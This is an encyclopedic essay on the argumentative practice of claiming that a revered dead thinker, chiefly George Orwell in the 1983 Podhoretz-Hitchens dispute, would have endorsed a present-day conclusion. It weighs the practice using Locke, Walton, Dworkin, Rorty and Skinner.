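# Claiming that a revered dead thinker would have agreed: authority laundering by extrapolated endorsement

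## What it means to say that a dead thinker would have agreed

People often support a present-day conclusion by saying that an admired dead figure would have agreed with it, for example that George Orwell would have welcomed this war or that Martin Luther King would have opposed that law. Such a claim is an *extrapolated endorsement*: it says that a person would have supported a conclusion they never commented on. Some of these claims can be given the harsher label *authority laundering*, which is descriptive and not an established technical term. It means passing off one's own view as a revered figure's so that audiences give it the figure's authority.

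### The quarrel over Orwell

In January 1983 *Harper's* magazine published "If Orwell Were Alive Today", an essay by Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*. Orwell, the English author of *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, had died in 1950 and would have been seventy-nine. Podhoretz had started out as a liberal but was a Reagan Republican by the end of the 1970s, according to The New Republic's *Norman Podhoretz Was the Ultimate Neocon*. He was a leading neoconservative, one of a group of American intellectuals, many of them formerly on the left, who wanted a harder line against the Soviet Union. Podhoretz ended the essay convinced that if Orwell were alive "he would be taking his stand with the neoconservatives and against the Left". Conor Cruise O'Brien quoted that sentence in his 1986 review of Podhoretz's collected essays for The New York Review of Books, and thought the piece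 the most politically ambitious in the book.

Podhoretz built the case mostly on Orwell's last two novels. *Generously Angry*, Armstrong's critical essay from the winter of 1984, sets out his points. Orwell had persistently criticized socialism as a socialist himself. *Animal Farm* is plainly about the Bolshevik seizure of power and Stalin's reign, and the tyranny in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is called Ingsoc, short for English Socialism, when Orwell could have given it a fascist name. Podhoretz added that Hitler and Nazism did not seem to have interested Orwell much. But Armstrong found 119 index references to Hitler in Orwell's collected essays, journalism and letters, against 57 to Stalin, and noted that Orwell reviewed *Mein Kampf* in 1940. An index count is a crude measure of interest, but this one makes it hard to believe that Orwell was indifferent to Hitler.

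*Harper's* printed an answer the following month in *An Exchange on Orwell* (1983), by Hitchens and Podhoretz. "I wish Orwell were alive today," wrote Christopher Hitchens, then a British socialist journalist, that year. "The democratic socialist camp needs him more than ever." *Four Faces of George Orwell*, a 1989 book review in the Christian Science Monitor, quotes that remark alongside Podhoretz's. In *Why Orwell Matters* (2002), Hitchens argued that Podhoretz had misquoted Orwell and so turned a writer with mixed feelings about America into a pro-American cold warrior. Orwell said in 1947 that "a socialist United States of Europe" seemed the only worthwhile political objective of the day, according to Christianity Today's *Uncompromising Positions* (2002).

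Hitchens had the easier case to make, since Orwell professed democratic socialism to the end. In the 1946 essay "Why I Write", Orwell said that every serious line he had written since 1936 had been "against totalitarianism and for democratic socialism, as I understand it". When American reviewers read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a rejection of socialism, he issued a denial from his hospital bed. Some passages are awkward for the socialist side too. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian who read Orwell as an opponent of the cold war itself, sets them out in Mises Daily's *George Orwell and the Cold War* (1986). Orwell thought American domination of Britain preferable to Russian domination. In an article from about the end of 1947, which he never published, he denounced neutralism and wanted the hoped-for socialist Europe to rely on American backing. Rothbard calls these views aberrations, though a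 reader on Podhoretz's side could as easily say they show where Orwell was heading. But Podhoretz needed to show that Orwell would have become a conservative, and siding with Washington against Moscow did not make anyone a conservative in 1949, when Britain's Labour government was doing the same.

### The parts of the claim

The *Harper's* essay illustrates the parts of an extrapolated endorsement. Podhoretz is the *claimant* and Orwell is the *thinker*. The *record* is what Orwell wrote, said and did, including his essays, letters and novels and his months in a Spanish militia. The *conclusion* is that the neoconservatives were on the right side of the politics of 1983. The *audience* is the people the claimant hopes to persuade, here mainly readers who admired Orwell but had not yet taken Podhoretz's side.

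The *extrapolation step* is the inference from a thinker's record to what the thinker would say about the present question. Podhoretz argues roughly that Orwell fell out with much of the left of the 1940s over Soviet communism, that the left of the 1980s was making the same mistake, and that Orwell would therefore have fallen out with it again, this time for good. The conclusion is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and critics dispute whether the question of what Orwell would have thought has an answer at all.

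An accurate reading of a thinker's record may still not show that he would have agreed. O'Brien accepted that Orwell's last two books were as anticommunist as any neoconservative could wish, but saw no reason to think that Orwell would have joined the neoconservatives. He pointed to another part of the record, Orwell's dislike of cliques, especially those of literary intellectuals who sought power as a group. O'Brien thought the neoconservatives of the 1980s fitted that description rather well.

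The novelist E. L. Doctorow, also writing in early 1983, concluded from the same novel that Orwell would be an American civil libertarian. According to Armstrong, Podhoretz focused on the socialism in the name "Ingsoc" and saw the danger abroad, while Doctorow focused on Ingsoc's tyranny and saw the danger at home. They can't both be entirely right about Orwell. One of them may be, but we can't tell which from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* alone.

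Hitchens's remark is modest, but it still involves extrapolation. To wish Orwell back for the democratic socialist camp is to assume that he would have kept his allegiance through thirty-three more years, including Hungary, Prague and Vietnam. Podhoretz makes a larger assumption, that Orwell would have changed sides (or that the sides would have changed around him), so it is reasonable to ask for less evidence before granting Hitchens's. Hitchens's assumption could still be wrong, since a fair number of anti-Stalinist socialists did move right over those years.

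### Quotation, interpretation and invention

When a writer quotes Orwell's stated view, anyone can check the claim against the page. A quotation can still mislead. Current Affairs' *Taking Orwell's Name In Vain* gives the example of Signet's edition of *Animal Farm*, which has sold over twenty million copies and cuts off Orwell's sentence from "Why I Write" after "totalitarianism", omitting his support for democratic socialism. John Rodden, a scholar of Orwell's reputation, calls this "the politics of ellipses". Printing the rest of the sentence corrects the quotation, but there is no original text that could correct a claim about what Orwell would have said in 1983.

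Interpretation concerns what the words on the page mean. Bernard Crick, Orwell's biographer, presented *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a satire on both East and West; O'Brien considered this a distortion and held that the target was Soviet society. The evidence on this question is the novel and what Orwell said about it. The statement that his publisher issued during his last illness, which Rothbard quotes, counts against O'Brien on this point. In it, Orwell said that part of the danger lay in the effect that preparing for total war with the USSR would have on socialist and liberal capitalist countries. He even suggested "hundred per cent American" as a name that an American Ingsoc might take.

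An extrapolated endorsement often takes an interpretation of the thinker's work as its first premise, and much of the argument over Podhoretz's essay was about how to read *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But even a correct account of what the novel meant in 1949 would not settle what Orwell would have thought of Ronald Reagan.

People sometimes invent quotations for a dead thinker openly, as a game. Julian Symons, a friend of Orwell's, mentions in the London Review of Books an Associated Press story that gave Orwell a New Yorker's diary for 1984, with notes on jogging and skirt lengths, and an imaginary interview about the Falklands War. If the inventor hides the invention, it is forgery, and a search of the thinker's collected works will usually give reason to suspect it. A search can't catch an extrapolated endorsement this way, because anyone who says the thinker "would have" agreed already concedes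 that the thinker never said so.

### Authority and the laundering comparison

Podhoretz was frank about why anyone would want to claim Orwell. Near the start of his essay, he wrote that having the greatest political writer of the age on one's side "gives confidence, authority, and weight to one's own political views". As O'Brien points out, Podhoretz was explaining other people's motives and rebuking the left for trying to steal a writer who, in his view, belonged to the neoconservatives. But the remark applies equally to the neoconservatives.

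An *argument from authority* supports a conclusion by pointing out that a certain person holds it. A patient who takes a drug because a doctor recommends it is reasoning this way. Such reasoning is often good, but it has to pass tests, such as whether the person knows the subject. An extrapolated endorsement also has to justify a further step, because the thinker does not hold the conclusion and the claimant only infers that the thinker would have held it.

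The laundering comparison concerns that gap. A money launderer runs the proceeds of crime through an honest business so that they look like its earnings. A suspect extrapolated endorsement similarly presents the claimant's view as the thinker's. When the editor of *Commentary* says that intellectuals should side with the neoconservatives, readers discount it as a partisan's opinion. The same opinion would seem more credible from Orwell, a socialist who was shot through the throat in Spain, because it would go against his own politics. Readers may forget that only the editor has expressed it.

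However, calling a claim *laundering* assumes that the thinker's name was attached to the view without justification, and some extrapolations may be sound. *Homage to Catalonia*, Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, describes how communists crushed their rivals on the left. Few readers of the book would doubt that he would have condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. The claimant may also be sincere. O'Brien thought that politics had distorted much of Podhoretz's criticism, but that Podhoretz sincerely believed it to be disinterested. *Extrapolated endorsement* is therefore the better name for the claim itself, with *laundering* kept for an accusation that the accuser has to substantiate in the particular case.

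### Claims from left and right

Both left and right have claimed Orwell, and each has accused the other of stealing him. Beatrix Campbell, in *Wigan Pier and beyond* (2013), an essay written around the start of 1984, expected "unseemly body snatching" by both. Rodden's 1989 book, *The Politics of Literary Reputation*, is a long study of Orwell's reputation since 1950, and one chapter collects guesses about what he would have thought of later events. Symons, reviewing the book, picks out the historian Paul Johnson, who believed Orwell would have become a strong Thatcherite, and the novelist John Wain, who invoked Orwell against the miners' leader Arthur Scargill. Granville Hicks, an American ex-Communist, thought Orwell would have opposed both Stalin and Senator Joe McCarthy. The oddest guess came from the novelist Mary McCarthy, who imagined Orwell angrily defending the American war in Vietnam.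 She meant this as a criticism of him, so a claim about what a dead thinker would have supported can also be used to damage the thinker's reputation.

People continued to claim Orwell's support after the cold war. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Orwell Abuse* (2007), David Rieff describes opponents of George W. Bush who were sure that Orwell would have recognised Newspeak in the White House's propaganda, and supporters of the Iraq war who were equally sure that Orwell, as a firm antitotalitarian, would have welcomed the fall of Saddam Hussein. Rieff compares both to the nineteenth-century politicians who settled debates by citing the Bible. Hitchens, who had earlier answered Podhoretz on behalf of the socialists, went on to invoke Orwell in support of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as Hart (2003) reports in *The Measure of All That Has Been Lost*.

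Critics of the practice also do it themselves. Alfred Kazin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1984, dismissed the neoconservatives' attempt to claim Orwell, then asserted that Orwell would have noted that the average American household watched television for seven hours and two minutes a day. Current Affairs mocks the right-wing broadcaster Paul Joseph Watson for saying that Orwell would have denounced the anti-fascist movement Antifa, and fairly answers him with a passage in which Orwell accepts that a revolution might make the London gutters run with blood. The same article then declares that Hillary Clinton's embrace of Henry Kissinger would have horrified Orwell.

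Vaninskaya (2008), in *The Orwell Century and After*, calls Orwell the mascot of every Western ideology from neoconservatism to democratic socialism, and observes that he founded no movement or school of thought. That may be part of the reason so many camps claim him. Marx has often been misrepresented too, but readers can check a claim about him against a recognisable doctrine. Orwell is known more for his honesty, and almost anybody would like to be associated with that reputation.

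Such claims are not equally sound just because both sides make them. Rodden separates relatively accurate images of Orwell from what he calls "defacements", and in a later book warns against "bounty hunters", whose admiration serves a cause and would not survive a disinterested look at the man. Some admirers have declined to claim Orwell for their side. The conservative writer Russell Kirk told Rodden, in an interview that the Kirk Center quotes, that claiming Orwell for the right is an abuse, just as claiming Edmund Burke for the left is. Kirk plainly thought that the record could rule out some endorsements, and if so, it might also support others.

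People disagree about how much the thinker's name can add, even to a careful claim. Sceptics hold that none of the thinker's authority passes to the conclusion, because the thinker never considered the question and the claimant did all the reasoning. Defenders of extrapolation reply that a thinker's principles apply to cases the thinker did not live to see, so a well-supported claim that the thinker would have agreed can bring some of that authority to a new question. A third view is that the speaker who names the thinker is asking admirers to act on commitments they already hold, and is not offering evidence that the conclusion is true.

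## The case that no authority passes to the conclusion

A sceptic can agree with Podhoretz that Orwell would have moved right and still deny that the essay gave anyone a reason to side with the neoconservatives. To the sceptic, this would be an interesting fact about Orwell, but it would not change the case for Reagan's foreign policy. The argument for this view begins with an old suspicion about why people defer to famous names.

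### Locke on deference and shame

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke lists four kinds of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to silence opposition. In one, the *argumentum ad verecundiam* (from a Latin word for modesty or shame), the speaker cites people known for their learning, rank or power. The hearer gives way because contradicting such people looks proud, and setting one's own opinion against "the current stream of antiquity" looks insolent.

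Locke objects that the hearer's silence doesn't show that the speaker is right, since "I may be modest, and therefore not oppose another man's persuasion". He finds similar faults in arguments that rely on the hearer having no better proof, and in those that work from the hearer's own principles (*ad hominem*). He thinks only the argument *ad judicium*, which uses proofs about the matter itself, teaches anybody anything. Deference may make people readier to accept the truth, but understanding has to come from "the nature of things themselves".

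Logic textbooks tend to use Locke's label for faulty appeals to experts, such as citing a physicist on diet. Goodwin (1997), in *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, argues that Locke was describing a different kind of authority. Goodwin sorts authorities by what people say of someone who ignores them. People call a soldier who ignores an order disobedient, a patient who ignores a prescription imprudent, and someone who contradicts Locke's eminent men impudent, which in the original Latin means shameless. Goodwin calls this third kind the authority of dignity and finds that it was strong in ancient Rome. The Senate of Cicero's day could not pass laws and had no executive power, yet its opinion alone made it the most powerful body in the state. When Mark Antony defied it, Cicero accused him of arrogance and shamelessness. In a letter asking an ally to help win a pardon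 for a friend, Cicero suggests giving "some likely reason or other", since the ally's approval would be more persuasive than the reason.

Goodwin also takes an example from Aristotle. Agesipolis consulted the oracle of Zeus at Olympia, then asked Apollo, Zeus's son, at Delphi whether he agreed. Apollo could hardly contradict his father, but if shame prevented him from doing so, his agreement added nothing to what Zeus had already told Agesipolis.

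Podhoretz's use of Orwell looks more like this than like a visit to the doctor. In 1983 plenty of living specialists read the Soviet press every week, and some of them shared his politics. He could have quoted them if he wanted expert backing. Orwell died before the Korean War and knew nothing of Brezhnev, détente or medium-range missiles, but readers on the left would be ashamed to find themselves opposing him. A reader who dismisses the essay seems to have let Orwell down, rather than to have been reckless like a patient who throws away the pills.

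Locke's standard may be too strict to settle the matter. First Things' *Lockean Individualism* quotes a reading of Locke in which he doubted that people should defer even to experts, and regarded beliefs taken on authority as "the floating of other Mens Opinions in our brains". Hardly anyone could live by that standard. Goodwin leaves open whether every appeal to dignity is a fallacy. Locke does establish that a reader's embarrassment at contradicting Orwell is no evidence about the politics of 1983. But Orwell's opinion might still be evidence, as a doctor's is, and the sceptic has to address that possibility separately.

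### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on how to tell a good appeal to expertise from a bad one. The form of argument he sets out has two premises. A source E is an expert in the subject to which a proposition A belongs, and E asserts that A is true. The conclusion is that A is true. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats this as a *defeasible* argument, meaning that it holds provisionally and new information can defeat it. He attaches six critical questions, and when someone raises one of them the argument lapses until it gets an adequate answer:

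- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

*The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls the list useful but fairly unsystematic, and the questions do overlap. They are still a fair test of Podhoretz's *If Orwell Were Alive Today* (1983), where E is Orwell and A is the claim that the neoconservatives were on the right side.

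Orwell does well on expertise. He had watched communists suppress their allies in Spain, and he understood political lying better than almost anyone then writing. In an earlier version of his list, Walton warns against citing sources for their celebrity. Orwell was a celebrity by 1983, but he had earned much of his fame. Under the same heading, Walton asks whether the source is biased, honest and conscientious. Orwell's reputation for honesty helps him both there and on trustworthiness.

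It is harder for Podhoretz to show that Orwell's expertise covers his conclusion. Orwell knew the British left of the 1940s at first hand and Stalin's Soviet Union at second hand. The neoconservatives' quarrel with the left in 1983 was partly about whether the Soviet Union under Andropov still had the same character and aims, and partly about how to deal with a country that had thousands of nuclear warheads. Knowing a great deal about the Moscow trials doesn't make anyone an authority on arms control. Orwell's expertise carries over quite well to the general question of whether communist governments tell the truth, but it covers much less of the programme that Podhoretz wanted readers to support.

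Checking whether experts are consistent with each other gives an odd result here. In Walton's standard example of a battle of experts, Bob asserts A, Bill asserts the opposite, and each has evidence. In the *Harper's* affair, both experts are Orwell. Podhoretz's Orwell joins the neoconservatives, while Doctorow's worries about civil liberties at home. A reader therefore can't resolve the conflict by asking which expert is better qualified.

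The appeal to Orwell fails on backup evidence because Orwell had none about events after January 1950. Podhoretz's essay does contain evidence about the 1980s, but Podhoretz collected and interpreted it himself. Walton shows why this failure matters more than some others. He uses a computer model of argument called Carneades, which treats some of the critical questions as exceptions, meaning that a critic who says the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, must give some support for the charge. The model treats backup evidence as an assumption, which the person making the argument must defend as soon as anyone asks about it. So a defender of Podhoretz could dismiss an unsupported insinuation about Orwell's honesty but would have to answer a question about his evidence.

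The opinion question is decisive because Orwell asserted nothing about the neoconservatives. In Carneades, "E asserts that A is true" is an ordinary premise of the argument, so without it there is no appeal to expert opinion to evaluate. Walton's original 1989 version was stricter and required the expert to assert that A is *known* to be true.

Podhoretz could reply that Walton's wording requires only an assertion that *implies* A, and Orwell did say that he preferred American domination to Russian. But to apply that remark to 1983, one has to add that the choice was still between those two dominations, that the neoconservatives' policies were the right way to make it, and that nothing Orwell cared about as a socialist outweighed it. Podhoretz supplies those premises himself. Whatever authority Orwell has attaches only to his own remark, and an argument is no stronger than its weakest premise.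 The sceptic can therefore respect everything Orwell said about Russia without granting the conclusion any of his authority.

ICAR's *Authority* (2021), an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, helps explain why a thinker's admirers are often the angriest critics of such claims. It separates objections to the authority (he was biased, his views are out of date) from objections to the citation (he never said it, or he meant something else). An objection to the citation leaves the thinker's standing intact. Dissent's *George Orwell and the Neoconservatives* objects to the citation when it complains that those who created the conservative Orwell ignored his own interpretation of his work.

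Even claims that experts actually made can be unreliable. Walton cites a 2010 book by David Freedman that concluded that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Walton thinks we should question experts more closely, but that it would be a mistake to give up on them. But a medical finding at least starts with a researcher studying patients. An extrapolated endorsement carries the ordinary risk that the expert is mistaken, plus the risk that the expert would have said something different.

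### Dworkin on agreements that nobody made

Political philosophers have argued at length over a similar problem, agreements that people would have made but did not. John Rawls asked readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes and ambitions, and argued that they would choose his two principles. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why that imagined choice should matter to anyone. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", whereas an actual contract is itself a reason to keep its terms, even for someone who made a bad bargain.

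Dworkin illustrates the point with a game of poker. Halfway through a hand, the players discover that the deck is a card short. One player proposes throwing in the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. The first replies that the second would certainly have agreed to this rule if somebody had suggested it before the game. Dworkin thinks the first player's real argument is that throwing in the hand is obviously fair and that only someone with money at stake would deny it. If the winning player can answer that argument, the claim that they would have agreed needs no separate answer.

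"Orwell would have agreed" often works in the same way. It can be a vivid way of saying that any honest opponent of tyranny would see the point. The argument then depends on whether that is true, and Orwell's name adds no authority.

Dworkin adds that if the player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted a game and would have given in to anything, his hypothetical agreement isn't even a sign of a good argument for the rule. A prediction about Orwell could be correct for a similar reason. He might have drifted right because he grew tired, or because his friends were drifting right. The neoconservatives would then be correct that he would have agreed with them, but his agreement would not support their views.

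However, the comparison is limited because testimony works differently from consent. Consent binds people because they give it. If a car's owner merely would have let a neighbour borrow it, nobody has given the neighbour permission. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares treating hypothetical consent as a substitute to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. A doctor's statement that a lump is harmless doesn't make it harmless, but it is useful because doctors say such things more often when they are true. The value of testimony therefore depends on how reliable the source is, and a source can be reliable whether or not it has spoken on a particular occasion.

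Suppose a patient has a rash and her doctor is on holiday. The nurse knows that the doctor has treated every rash of this kind with the same cream for twenty years. "The doctor would have prescribed the cream" is hypothetical testimony, and it gives the patient a good reason to try the cream. Dworkin's slogan doesn't apply here, because hypothetical testimony can be evidence even though nobody has testified.

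The sceptic can accept this and still use the comparison. The nurse's inference works because the rash is ordinary. If the rash has an unusual edge that the doctor would have noticed, the prediction fails just when a consultation would have helped. Actual testimony can surprise the person who asks for it, whereas the imagined verdict on 1983 could reflect only what Podhoretz had noticed about that year and thought relevant.

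Dworkin allows one exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would consent, because his will already inclined that way at the time. Dworkin contrasts this with a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. No court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. The cases differ in what has changed since the person's attitude was last known. A claim that Orwell would have condemned a 1949 show trial he happened not to write about resembles the transfusion. A claim about his allegiance in 1983, thirty-three years after his death, is closer to the painting.

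### If the reasons are good, the name is idle

The poker argument can be turned into a dilemma for anyone who invokes a dead thinker. If the thinker's reasons, once spelled out, establish the conclusion, they would establish it just as well with no name attached, so the name adds no support. If the reasons fall short, any further conviction the audience feels comes from the name.

Enoch gives a stricter version of the first half for the case of consent. In outline it runs as follows:

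1. A doctor may give an unconscious patient blood because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she wants to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the blood because she wants to go on living, and the imagined consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch argues that hypothetical consent still matters sometimes, because it can connect what others do to a person with that person's deepest commitments. This argument depends on the value of autonomy, so it doesn't help Podhoretz. Respecting Orwell's wishes has no bearing on whether the neoconservatives were right.

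Many endorsements add nothing to the argument. In a Mises Daily essay, Rothbard accuses Podhoretz of trying to conscript Orwell, then remarks that Orwell, if alive, would find the distortion wryly amusing. Rothbard's case about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would be just as strong without that remark. Such an endorsement does little harm and may make the prose livelier. Sceptics worry more about a reader who notices gaps in an argument and lets Orwell's reputation fill them.

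Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably reply that a judge's verdict is sometimes evidence beyond any reasons we can state. Goodwin mentions a mechanic who tells a car owner to twist a certain part but cannot say why. The owner would be foolish to wait for an explanation. The same may be true of politics. Orwell recognised what was happening in Spain while many cleverer people in London were explaining it away, and he probably could not have written down everything that alerted him. If someone with that history says that a new movement seems tyrannical, his saying so is a reason for suspicion before he gives any argument. The dilemma, on which the name is either redundant or illegitimate, leaves out this possibility. When the stated reasons are good but inconclusive, a reliable judge's verdict can properly add to them.

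This defeats the dilemma as a general objection to authority, but it does less to support extrapolated endorsements, because the mechanic has to hear the engine. Orwell likewise needed something to respond to, such as a pamphlet, a turn of phrase or the mood of a meeting, before he could sense what he couldn't explain. A claimant who works from Orwell's published principles is using only the part of his judgment that he put into words. The part he couldn't put into words made his actual verdict worth more than the argument, and it was lost when he died.

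After seeing hundreds of engines inspected, an apprentice can sometimes predict which ones the mechanic will reject without understanding why. Such a prediction carries information. So the sceptic should claim that an extrapolated endorsement has evidential weight only where the record contains many verdicts on questions much like the new one, not that it can never have any. Orwell's record comes close to that on communist propaganda, but it contains nothing comparable on whether a socialist should join a conservative coalition against the Soviet Union.

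Enoch notes that people can use "What would Jesus do?" as a test without believing that Jesus's choice would *make* an action right. They treat the answer as evidence. But the test is useful only if it is easier to work out what Jesus would do than to weigh the reasons directly. Enoch thinks such cases may be untypical but are surely possible. Working out what Orwell would have thought of Reagan's policy in 1983 seems harder than judging the policy directly, because it requires knowing a good deal about Orwell as well as about the policy.

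### When the appeal becomes a fallacy

An argument can be weak without being fallacious. For Walton, an appeal to expertise becomes fallacious when someone treats the expert's word as beyond question, or exploits other people's tendency to do so. He describes a halo effect around the pronouncements of authorities, which a clever speaker can use to make anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. This is the shame Locke described, applied to experts. ICAR similarly considers citing an authority legitimate when it opens a debate, because it then only shifts the burden of proof to whoever disagrees, and fallacious when it is meant to close the debate.

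By that standard, Podhoretz's essay was not a fallacy, whatever its other faults. He argued from particular books, and he and Hitchens then debated the claim in the same magazine. Readers could see where the inference began and challenge it there. The same claim becomes fallacious when a speaker drops the "would have" and says that Orwell was on the neoconservatives' side, because the premise that fails Walton's opinion question then appears to hold. It also becomes fallacious when the speaker answers an objection to the policy by asking whether the objector thinks he knows better than Orwell, since the objector may know more about 1983 than Orwell did.

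### Why moral and political questions are harder

Outsiders can find out whether the doctor and the mechanic are any good, which they can't do for Orwell. In *Free Speech on the Internet*, Leiter (2024) adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority to say that people are epistemic authorities for us if following them makes us much more likely to believe what is true than working it out for ourselves. For example, Leiter cannot assess research by his colleague, the astronomer Wendy Freedman, on how fast the universe expands. But he can see that a leading university appointed her, that the National Academy of Sciences elected her, and that a philosopher of science whose judgment he trusts vouches for her.

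Such signs exist because astronomers can, in the end, compare their claims with measurements. No academy certifies anyone as reliable on how much risk of war to accept for other people's freedom. Leiter thinks the American press and schools of the later twentieth century taught the public many truths about nature, but he notes that even they did much worse where powerful social and economic interests were at stake. Most questions on which people quote Orwell involve such interests.

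Appealing to Orwell's authority is partly circular. Readers revere him for having been right, but on moral and political questions they judge who was right by their own views. A socialist and a neoconservative can both praise his judgment because each counts the times he agreed with them. Almost everyone now accepts that he was right about Stalin when that view was unfashionable, and this should count for something. But admirers tend to forget his mistakes. In *The Lion and the Unicorn* (1941), Orwell wrote that Britain could not win the war without introducing socialism, but Britain won it under Churchill, a Conservative.

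Political questions also mix facts with values, and a thinker's authority may cover only one of them. Someone with a good record of judging Soviet behaviour could have helped answer the hard factual question of whether a larger arms budget would make Moscow more cautious. But whether that caution was worth the money and the danger was a question of values. A claimant who says only that Orwell "would have supported the policy" doesn't separate the two questions, and so makes Orwell's insight into the Soviet system seem to justify a whole order of priorities.

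Finally, people usually want a moral opinion to be backed by reasons as well as correct. Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, warns that expert opinion can overwhelm a person's own deliberation about right and wrong, even when the experts disagree. A patient who takes the right pill on a doctor's word needs nothing more from the doctor. But someone who votes for a war only because Orwell would have supported it can't explain to a conscript what the war is for, even if the voter is right to support it.

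## The case that a thinker's principles can be carried to new questions

Anyone who buys a book for a friend is predicting what the friend will think of something they haven't read. A widow turns down an invitation because her husband couldn't stand the host, and an executor decides what to do with furniture the will doesn't mention. These people rely on what someone said and did, and they are often right. Defenders of extrapolated endorsement see no reason why the same inference should be improper when the person is famous and dead.

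They can also argue that a principle applies to cases its author never considered. Someone who says that no government should imprison people for their opinions has taken a position on governments that don't exist yet. If a state founded next year jails poets for their opinions, we don't need to ask the speaker whether the principle applies. Anyone who refuses to apply it to the new state is treating it as a list of the cases its author had in mind.

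The defender need only claim that a well-grounded prediction of the thinker's opinion deserves some of the weight of the opinion itself, just as we can give some weight to the word of a nurse who knows which cream the doctor always prescribes. The prediction deserves less weight than the opinion because it could be wrong, and how much less depends on how good the inference is. Historians of philosophy have argued for decades about inferences of this sort.

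### Rorty's re-educated philosophers

The American philosopher Richard Rorty gave a sympathetic account of the practice in *The Historiography of Philosophy* (1984), an essay on how philosophers write about their predecessors. Critics had accused some philosophers of forcing old texts to fit current journal debates, and said that Aristotle and Kant should not have to take sides in disputes they never heard of. Rorty replied that writing about predecessors involves two legitimate tasks, and that philosophers should do both "but do them separately".

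Rorty's essay describes four genres of writing about past philosophers. *Historical reconstruction* works out what a thinker would have said to people of his own time, in terms they shared. In *rational reconstruction*, the writer treats the dead philosopher as a colleague, imagines teaching him what people have learned since his death, and then argues with him. *Geistesgeschichte*, roughly the history of the mind, tells a long story about which questions deserve to count as philosophical and who philosophy's heroes are, as Hegel did. *Doxography*, which Rorty wanted people to stop writing, goes through the standard great names and reports what each thought about a fixed list of topics.

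Rorty's example of rational reconstruction is *The Bounds of Sense*, P. F. Strawson's 1966 book on Kant. Strawson and Kant both rejected Hume's picture of experience as a collection of separate mental atoms. But Kant mixed good arguments against that picture with much less plausible claims about what the mind creates. Strawson shows how Kant could have kept the arguments and dropped the rest, using ideas from philosophers such as Wittgenstein, who wrote long after Kant's death. Rorty admits that such exercises are anachronistic. In a passage quoted in *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014), he adds that "if they are conducted in full knowledge of their anachronism, they are unobjectionable".

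Rorty's view of meaning gives the defender a stronger argument. Rorty (2021) holds, in *Історіографія філософії*, the Ukrainian translation of the essay, that finding out what people meant largely means finding out how they would have answered questions about what they had said. A reader who understands a sentence of Orwell's can therefore answer, on his behalf, some questions that nobody asked him. If Rorty is right, interpreting a text already involves some extrapolation, so a critic can't accept interpretation and reject all extrapolation.

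Some of these answers are more secure than others. Rorty thought historians could agree on what Locke would have said to a Hobbes who had lived a few decades longer, and a manuscript might even turn up in which Locke imagines that conversation. Neither can be expected for a conversation between Plato and modern philosophers. Followers of Frege, Popper and Heidegger would each teach Plato different things before arguing with him, so each would face a different Plato. Rorty saw no harm in that, but it matters to someone who wants Plato's support, because a re-educated Plato may simply have picked up his opinions from his teacher.

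Rorty also acknowledges how much living commentators contribute. Modern commentators sometimes say that Plato "really" believed all words to be names. Rorty takes them to mean that Plato would need this premise to defend his views against today's philosophers on a topic he never considered. The premise is a friendly suggestion from the commentator. The sceptic objected to much the same thing in Podhoretz, who supplied the premises that took Orwell from opposing Stalin to supporting Reagan.

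Rorty's imagined conversations only partly help the defender, because in them the living teach the dead. Part of their purpose, Rorty explains, is to reassure us that the dead could be persuaded to accept our reasons for disagreeing with them. His Aristotle gives up his belief in real essences because modern philosophers have shown him better arguments. Podhoretz, by contrast, wanted the living to learn from Orwell. Rational reconstruction is a respectable way to bring the dead into present debates, but it doesn't turn their agreement into evidence. For evidence, the defender has to stay close to historical reconstruction, where the record limits what the thinker can be made to say.

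### Skinner's constraint

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the British historian Quentin Skinner argued that historians must not say that people meant or did something they "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what they had meant or done.

One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars debated whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which makes that division a condition of political freedom. But the historical argument behind the doctrine first appeared about two centuries after he died, and his own remarks came from Aristotle's *Politics* and weren't about freedom. Skinner thought the whole debate meaningless and blamed scholars on both sides for searching the text for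 an answer, since Marsilius couldn't have been contributing to a debate whose terms he didn't have.

Some admirers of Martin Luther King still break this rule. *The Other America* (2009), the San Francisco Bay View's reprint of a speech King gave at Stanford University in April 1967, includes praise from the novelist Ishmael Reed, who wrote in 1989 that King "foresees the rise of Reaganism" and "Yuppie solipsism" in the speech. When King spoke, Ronald Reagan had been governor of California for about three months, and nobody had yet coined the word *yuppie*. King did talk about the white backlash, and pointed out that California had voted down a fair housing law before anyone rioted in Watts. A historian who follows Skinner could say that King described attitudes that later helped Reagan, but not that he foresaw Reaganism, because King had no words for that idea.

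However, the rule covers only descriptions of what a thinker meant or did. "Orwell would have joined the neoconservatives by 1983" is a claim about what Orwell would have come to think, so asserting it doesn't break the rule. Rorty accepted both the rule and this limit on it. People may still ask what Locke would have said about trade unions, or Aristotle about the moons of Jupiter, as long as they don't present the answer as what Locke or Aristotle meant.

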